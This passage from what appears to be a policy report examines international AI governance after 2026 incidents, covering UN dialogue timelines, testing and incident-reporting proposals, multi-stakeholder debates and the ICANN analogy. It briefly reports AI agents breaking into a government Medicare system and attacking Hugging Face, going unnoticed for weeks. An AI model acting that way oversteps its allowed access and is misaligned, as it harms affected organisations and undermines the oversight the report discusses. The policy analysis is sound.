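Four days after the American and Chinese announcement, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. An auditor with good access might have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI missed before July. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and no foreign government is a party to it, so Australia could not complain under it if a company ignored its terms.

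### An international gap or a national job

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence that these incidents exposed a gap in multilateral rules. An American company's agents attacked another American company, which noticed and cut off their access. The United States could have required a faster report or a wider investigation under its own law.

Even in the Medicare case, an international duty to notify would have solved only part of the problem. For up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI had not recorded it and so had nothing to report. Only better monitoring of its own agents could have shortened that period, and the United States is the government best placed to require it. Australia was responsible for the nine days its own officials took to pass the news to the prime minister's office, and a treaty would not have made them act sooner. Services Australia has also been slow to give warnings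 itself, reporting 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to an audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

For the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, the company knew that its agent had broken into a government system but the government did not, and no clear rule required OpenAI to report it. Australia could close this gap for itself with a law requiring foreign developers to report such incidents, and it has some leverage because OpenAI wants to do business there. A smaller or poorer country might struggle to get a senior executive to attend a hearing, let alone enforce a fine. With more than 100 organisations affected worldwide, separate national laws could also leave developers with many different deadlines and definitions.

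Incident response should stay national, but governments need an international rule for passing on warnings. The rule could follow the model of the nuclear accident convention, with the government of the developer's home country collecting the report and passing it at once to a contact point in the affected country. This would not require a global regulator, but the United States would first have to require its developers to report incidents. In 2026, it did so only through state laws with narrow definitions.

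Governments would also have to decide which incidents require an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the United States and China to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would keep the number of alerts manageable. But the Medicare breach disrupted no services and, as far as OpenAI could tell, exposed no patient records, so it would not have triggered an alert, and Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

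## The 2027 review and the dispute over multi-stakeholder governance

Governments that want a UN rule for passing on warnings about AI incidents will have their next chances in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and governments will review the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens in September. Researchers and officials have suggested several ways to use these meetings, most of which need companies and outside experts to share the work with governments. Specialists disagree about whether such arrangements can control advanced AI.

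### The calendar

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea to co-chair the second dialogue. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit where ministers described severe AI risks in some detail, so its diplomats should know the subject. It also has commercial ambitions in AI and is seeking to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

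The dialogue takes place on 3 and 4 May, back to back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation, according to UN Geneva. The UN AI Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion. The separate AI summit in Switzerland follows in June.

Preparations for the review of the Compact have also begun. According to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, UN staff collect data for a progress report by the Secretary-General, and the President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators, who consult governments on the format of the review meeting. The UN specifies only the session in which the review will take place, and that session runs until September 2028. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, puts the meeting in September 2027.

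If that date holds, the schedule is tight. The co-chairs of the Geneva dialogue met in July 2026 and published their summary in September. A similar delay in 2027 would leave governments about two months to read the new summary before the review. The new co-chairs therefore need to settle most of the substance before May. They start from their predecessors' summary, which recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

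### What "common understandings" could contain

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) requires the new co-chairs to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which then feed into the review. The resolution does not define "common understandings".

The easiest outcome would be a short list of subjects based on the four points of convergence from Geneva. For example, governments could agree that computing power and skills should reach more countries, since this is hard to oppose and would create no obligations.

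Agreeing on shared terms would be more useful. In its submission to the first dialogue, the OECD suggested building on its definitions of an AI system and an AI incident, and on its common framework for reporting incidents. Governments could agree on what belongs in an incident report without promising to send one. That would be a modest step, but governments cannot easily exchange warnings if they disagree about what counts as an incident.

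A priority area on testing would be the outcome most relevant to advanced AI. In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a speaker quoted in a United Nations transcript the next day. Even an agreement to work towards comparable pre-release tests for the most capable models would go further than anything in the Compact. It would still be soft law because, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out, the dialogue cannot produce binding results.

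### Who could block them

The paragraph that creates this task contains no voting rule. In practice, co-chairs who must find agreement will look for wording that no major group rejects, so a determined government can often keep a subject out by telling them privately that it will object. The United States is the most likely to keep out common tests, given its opposition to global governance of AI. But Russia, India and the Group of 77 also showed during the Compact negotiations that they were willing to hold up a text.

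No government has a formal veto. If supporters put the common understandings into a General Assembly resolution, a majority could vote to adopt them. The Group of 77, with 134 of the 193 members, could defeat almost any text if it voted together. The vote on the panel's members showed that the United States could not do the same.

Outvoting the United States would achieve little on testing, however, because most of the leading developers are there. Whatever the Assembly's rules allow, a common method for testing advanced models needs US and probably Chinese consent to have much effect. Even if governments cannot agree on a joint statement supporting common tests, the co-chairs can record in their own summary of the dialogue that many delegations wanted them.

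### New York University's roadmap

The most detailed proposal for the dialogue is Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which New York University's Center on International Cooperation published with Norwegian funding. It calls on governments to negotiate one "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes on the evaluation of frontier models, information integrity, access to AI infrastructure, governments' own use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and the division of work among institutions.

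Under the first annex, the UN AI Panel and national regulators would develop a common testing framework with shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. Developers would supply safety data and information about their models.

Suppose public institutes in two countries test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. At present, they may use different questions, give the model different tools and reach different conclusions. Under a common framework, they could use the same risk category and similar test conditions, and the developer would disclose a result that passed an agreed threshold. A third country without a testing institute could then make some use of the findings. The paper does not go into this much detail and leaves the thresholds to later work.

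Camelli and de Mooij divide the process into three phases over 24 months. Governments would agree on the six annexes in the first six months, spend the next year in discussions based on the panel's work, and use the last six months to negotiate the text for submission to the General Assembly. The panel would write technical briefs on safety thresholds and evaluation methods. A small secretariat would coordinate the process with advice from a group of governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts, but governments would control the final text.

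The plan has two serious problems. It relies on the panel to validate safety data, define test procedures and recommend benchmarks, but the panel is mandated only to synthesise existing research without prescribing policy. Governments would have to widen that mandate or give the work to another body, such as the international network of AI institutes. The plan is also behind schedule. The first dialogue was supposed to produce agreement on the structure of the roadmap, but the Geneva co-chairs' points of convergence include neither the annexes nor a framework for evaluating frontier models.

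### Comparable tests and shared incident reports

A second proposal, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), came out in November from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Beijing and the University of Cambridge led the project. Other contributors came from the risk management group SaferAI and from Chinese developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The conference's previous report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), argued for a system centred on the UN. The new report starts from existing national arrangements and looks for ways to connect them.

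The main problem the report identifies in evaluation is that a model may appear safe in one test and dangerous in another because the testers used different tasks or definitions. Evaluators would therefore publish their test conditions and the limits of their conclusions. They would also separate a model's underlying harmful abilities from the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards, because a thief who steals the model's weights may be able to remove those safeguards, which would make the lower risk estimate misleading. Institutes would begin by exchanging methods and testing models together, and only later consider accepting one another's results.

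Outsiders would also check whether developers keep their promises. They would review a company's commitments and records, then test how its systems behave, and eventually use technical methods such as hardware that can confirm what software it is running. These technical methods are still largely a research goal.

The report recommends describing incidents with common fields for what happened, which systems were involved and how severe the harm was. Governments would have specialist contact points, criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding, and they would hold joint exercises. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran a similar multinational exercise for disease outbreaks.

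The proposal also covers near misses, so it could apply to cases like the Medicare breach, which would probably fall below the threshold of the American and Chinese alert channel. But the World Internet Conference does not propose a specific deadline or say which near misses a government must pass on, and negotiators would be most likely to disagree on these points.

Few countries are ready to operate such a system. The report examined public information on 24 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and counted how many had relatively stable arrangements for each task.

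| Task | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| **Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test methods** | 14 |
| **Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises** | 7 |
| **Reporting incidents and near misses** | 6 |
| **Controlling risks and permissions at deployment** | 5 |

Twice as many countries had good arrangements for joining international work as for telling one another about incidents. These counts depend on what governments publish, so they may miss confidential arrangements between security agencies. The sample also includes only three low-income or lower-middle-income countries, so the worldwide share with working arrangements is probably lower than in the sample.

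### The UN as coordinator

The least ambitious idea is for the UN to connect existing bodies without taking over their work. When Guterres launched the dialogue in September 2025, he said it would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations and give coordination an "inclusive, stable home", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, called it a "dialogue of dialogues".

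Under the sixth annex of the NYU roadmap, the Secretary-General would map the existing bodies, identify gaps and offer governments three models for coordinating them: a council, an inter-agency mechanism or an observatory. Standards bodies would keep writing standards, and the UN would help governments compare their rules. Camelli and de Mooij expect some resistance from supporters of the G7 process, who may see a UN coordinator as a competitor. They point to international tax, where a UN convention and an OECD/G20 process have raised similar concerns about duplication.

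*The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposed a small number of workstreams, each with named leaders from different regions, a fixed reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. The proposal drew partly on the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments take turns answering questions about their human rights records. A similar process for AI might require a government that hosts developers to explain every few years how it checks their safety tests. Other governments would hear its answer, though there would be no penalty for a poor one.

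A coordinator is politically easier to set up than a new regulator because it doesn't take powers away from anyone. For the same reason, it learns only what others choose to report. The UN's record on coordination is also discouraging, since few of its AI initiatives involve more than one UN body.

### Who would do the work and who would pay

| Proposal | Who would do what | Information needed | Who would pay |
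|---|---|---|---|
| **NYU evaluation framework** | The UN panel and regulators write it; developers disclose; governments approve | Safety data and access to models | Not specified |
| **Comparable tests and incident reporting** | Developers keep records; specialists test; governments set duties and pass on warnings | Test conditions, results, incidents and near misses | Not specified |
| **UN as coordinator** | The UN maps bodies and convenes them; each keeps its own work | Reports from governments and existing bodies | Voluntary contributions and existing UN resources |

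The blanks in the last column matter because this work can be expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity cost more than US$500,000 a day, although it was unusually large. Voluntary donors can stop paying, and testers paid directly by developers would depend on the companies they assessed.

Host governments could solve this by charging developers a compulsory fee to help fund a public testing body. Companies would then pay without choosing the tester. None of the three proposals includes such a fee, and it would again depend mainly on the United States and China.

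### The case for sharing the work

The strongest argument for multi-stakeholder governance is the expertise it brings in. Developers know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and how their staff use it internally. The World Internet Conference notes that companies have the most direct knowledge of development and testing, but that outsiders cannot confirm from a company's statements alone that it has put its safeguards in place. Independent experts can help governments understand what developers tell them, and sometimes notice what developers have missed.

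Companies and experts can also move faster than diplomats. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks while the Council of Europe's treaty still needed ratifications. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just as quickly, as Anthropic showed when it revised its framework.

Supporters also appeal to legitimacy. AI affects people whose governments may not represent them well, and civil society can bring evidence that diplomats lack. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at a Geneva meeting the day after the first dialogue discussed the weakness of safeguards in languages with little training data. An English-language test designed only by American or British experts could miss this weakness. Global Network Initiative also reported on a session whose moderator argued that norms, standards and meetings can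 give useful direction while regulation catches up.

Finally, supporters argue that governments cannot make rules work without companies, because companies control the systems. Camelli and de Mooij write that all three parts of their roadmap depend on structured engagement with industry. This is a good reason to involve developers in designing a test, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether the test applies to them, since control over a dangerous product is normally why governments regulate its maker.

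### The case against

Companies have a conflict of interest when they help set limits on their own products. A developer gains money and prestige by releasing a more capable model, while other people bear much of the risk. Even a developer that wants to be careful may fear losing to a competitor that is not. This fear was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

Unequal resources make the problem worse. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. A large developer can also afford staff to attend every consultation, but a small charity or a poor country's mission often cannot.

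The Geneva meeting on 8 July had 180 participants, including 70 from civil society and 17 from industry. Participants still complained that consultation was often symbolic and that nobody explained how their comments affected the outcome. The closed final talks on the Compact lend support to these complaints, although a meeting with so many campaigners was likely to produce them. Participants also wanted a safety system that did not concentrate expertise in the West.

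These arrangements also lack sanctions. A stakeholder forum can criticise a developer or publish a report, but the developer can ignore it. Participants in Geneva asked for agreed red lines, duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, and workable rules on liability. Governments would have to legislate to meet these demands.

Rivalry between the United States and China is a different kind of obstacle, because each government may treat a common test as a way for the other to learn its companies' secrets or slow them down. Camelli and de Mooij warn that the dialogue could become a struggle for dominance over standards and institutions. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report criticised export controls as a zero-sum approach that reduces the room for cooperation.

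This last objection applies at least as much to arrangements between governments alone. Experts can sometimes keep working together when diplomats cannot, as the researchers from Beijing and Cambridge did. But they cannot share confidential model data if their governments or employers forbid it, so their cooperation will probably be most productive on methods.

### Maas and Chesterman on who holds power

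The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a more hopeful account in his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Chesterman reviewed. Maas rejects the view that AI is too unpredictable, or its development too inevitable, for governments to make meaningful choices now. He thinks countries have a common interest in cooperating because separate rules create uncertainty and let companies move to the most permissive jurisdiction.

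According to the review, Maas argues that regulators have limited attention, so they should look first at how a technology changes society and then decide whether to target its developers or its users. Maas also argues that they should expect AI to change law itself, by exposing outdated rules and giving governments new ways to monitor treaties. Finally, Maas recommends working with the many overlapping institutions that already exist, because although such a system can be untidy, its members can try different approaches and learn from one another.

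Maas offers ways to judge whether a governance system is effective, resilient and coherent, but chooses not to propose a single institution. On advanced AI, he doubts that governments can ban techniques, because most have both harmful and harmless uses. He prefers to focus on what AI systems can do.

Chesterman agrees that global AI governance is already a patchwork, but he objects to the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in Maas's book. In Chesterman's view, Maas explains why "we" need global governance but not why those who hold power would create it. Governments and companies hold different kinds of power and have different incentives and no common plan, so nobody may be willing to build even a well-designed system.

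Chesterman is also more pessimistic about timing. He argues that major changes in international institutions usually require a crisis, as when the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the UN. He accepts that governments can sometimes act faster, citing the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For AI, he thinks the main gap is the lack of red lines on systems that humans could not control or contain. He would add minimum transparency rules so that people can trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state.

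The events of 2026 support Chesterman's view of who controls information, since Australia had to wait for OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare breach. The incidents were also a small test of his claim about crises, and they led to inquiries, voluntary promises and an alert channel between two governments, but no multilateral duty to report.

Maas's argument holds up better on how rules develop. The OECD's definition of an AI system spread into EU law, and California law now requires safety frameworks, which companies first adopted voluntarily. In these cases overlapping institutions learned from each other, but they needed a legislature to make what they had learned binding.

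The main question is whether governments lack power over developers or choose not to use it. The American case mostly suggests that they choose not to. The United States can restrict the worldwide sale of advanced chips, so it could also require a company in California to report that its agent had broken into a foreign government's system. Chesterman's account of private power is accurate, but some of that power exists because governments have left decisions to companies.

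### Whether ICANN's conditions hold for advanced AI

Supporters of multi-stakeholder governance can cite ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Five conditions helped ICANN succeed, and advanced AI only partly meets them.

| What helped ICANN | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| **Control of a shared resource that everyone needs** | Partly: developers need chips and computing power, but no neutral body controls them |
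| **Contracts with a real penalty** | Mostly absent |
| **Competitors gain from one system** | Yes for test methods and some warnings; no for stopping development |
| **A narrow remit** | Only for specific technical tasks |
| **Support from the US government** | Absent for global governance; present for voluntary arrangements at home |

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to the domain name system's master list. In principle, governments or industry could copy ICANN's chain of contracts. Cloud companies would require customers training very large models to pass an independent safety test, and would cut off any that refused.

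This would work poorly on its own. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop AI models, so they would be enforcing rules against themselves and their competitors. Some other developers run their own data centres. Unlike a domain name, which a registrar can cancel, a model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Chip exports offer a stronger means of control, which governments already have.

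The difference in incentives matters even more. Companies follow ICANN's rules partly because leaving the system would cut them off from customers, whereas an AI developer that ignores a shared limit may release a better model before its competitors.

ICANN is still a useful example for narrow tasks where developers benefit from cooperation. Most developers would prefer one safety test that many countries accept to a different test in each. They also have reason to share warnings about an attack that could affect all of them. These benefits could lead developers to adopt a common test procedure or incident form, but a company would not give up a profitable model for them.

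### Assessing evidence, setting standards and enforcing them

Experts from different countries have assessed evidence well together, both in the International AI Safety Report and on the UN AI Panel. The panel warned about loss of control, which governments had left out of their own texts. It seems reasonable to let a few company employees take part as long as they disclose their interests and others can challenge them.

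The main weakness is limited access to information. The panel relied heavily on what developers had published, and METR and Redwood Research examined only the week of the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI asked them to study. Experts should do the analysis, but governments need to give them a legal right to the information so that developers can't choose which week an investigator examines.

The record on standards is mixed because standards involve two kinds of decision. One kind is technical, such as how to run a test, describe an incident or define a system. Multi-stakeholder groups have handled these decisions fairly well. An expert group that included companies, trade unions and academics prepared the OECD's AI principles, and the AI institutes learned from their joint tests where their methods differed.

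The other decision is how much risk to accept, and companies have handled it badly. The Seoul commitments let each developer set its own thresholds, and most frameworks did not define them measurably. Governments have done little better, failing to produce the shared thresholds they had planned before the Paris summit. Governments should still decide, because the choice affects people who never agreed to take the risk, and voters can at least remove a government that gets it wrong.

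There is almost no evidence that multi-stakeholder arrangements can enforce commitments. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments still had not published the frameworks they had promised, and they faced no consequences. The EU and California can impose fines, but it is too early to tell how well these powers work. Within a few months, Australia's parliamentary inquiry obtained documents, an apology and a promise of faster warnings.

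Outside groups can still help governments find violations. SaferAI's researchers noticed that xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety results it had promised in its framework, but they could not fine the company or delay the release.
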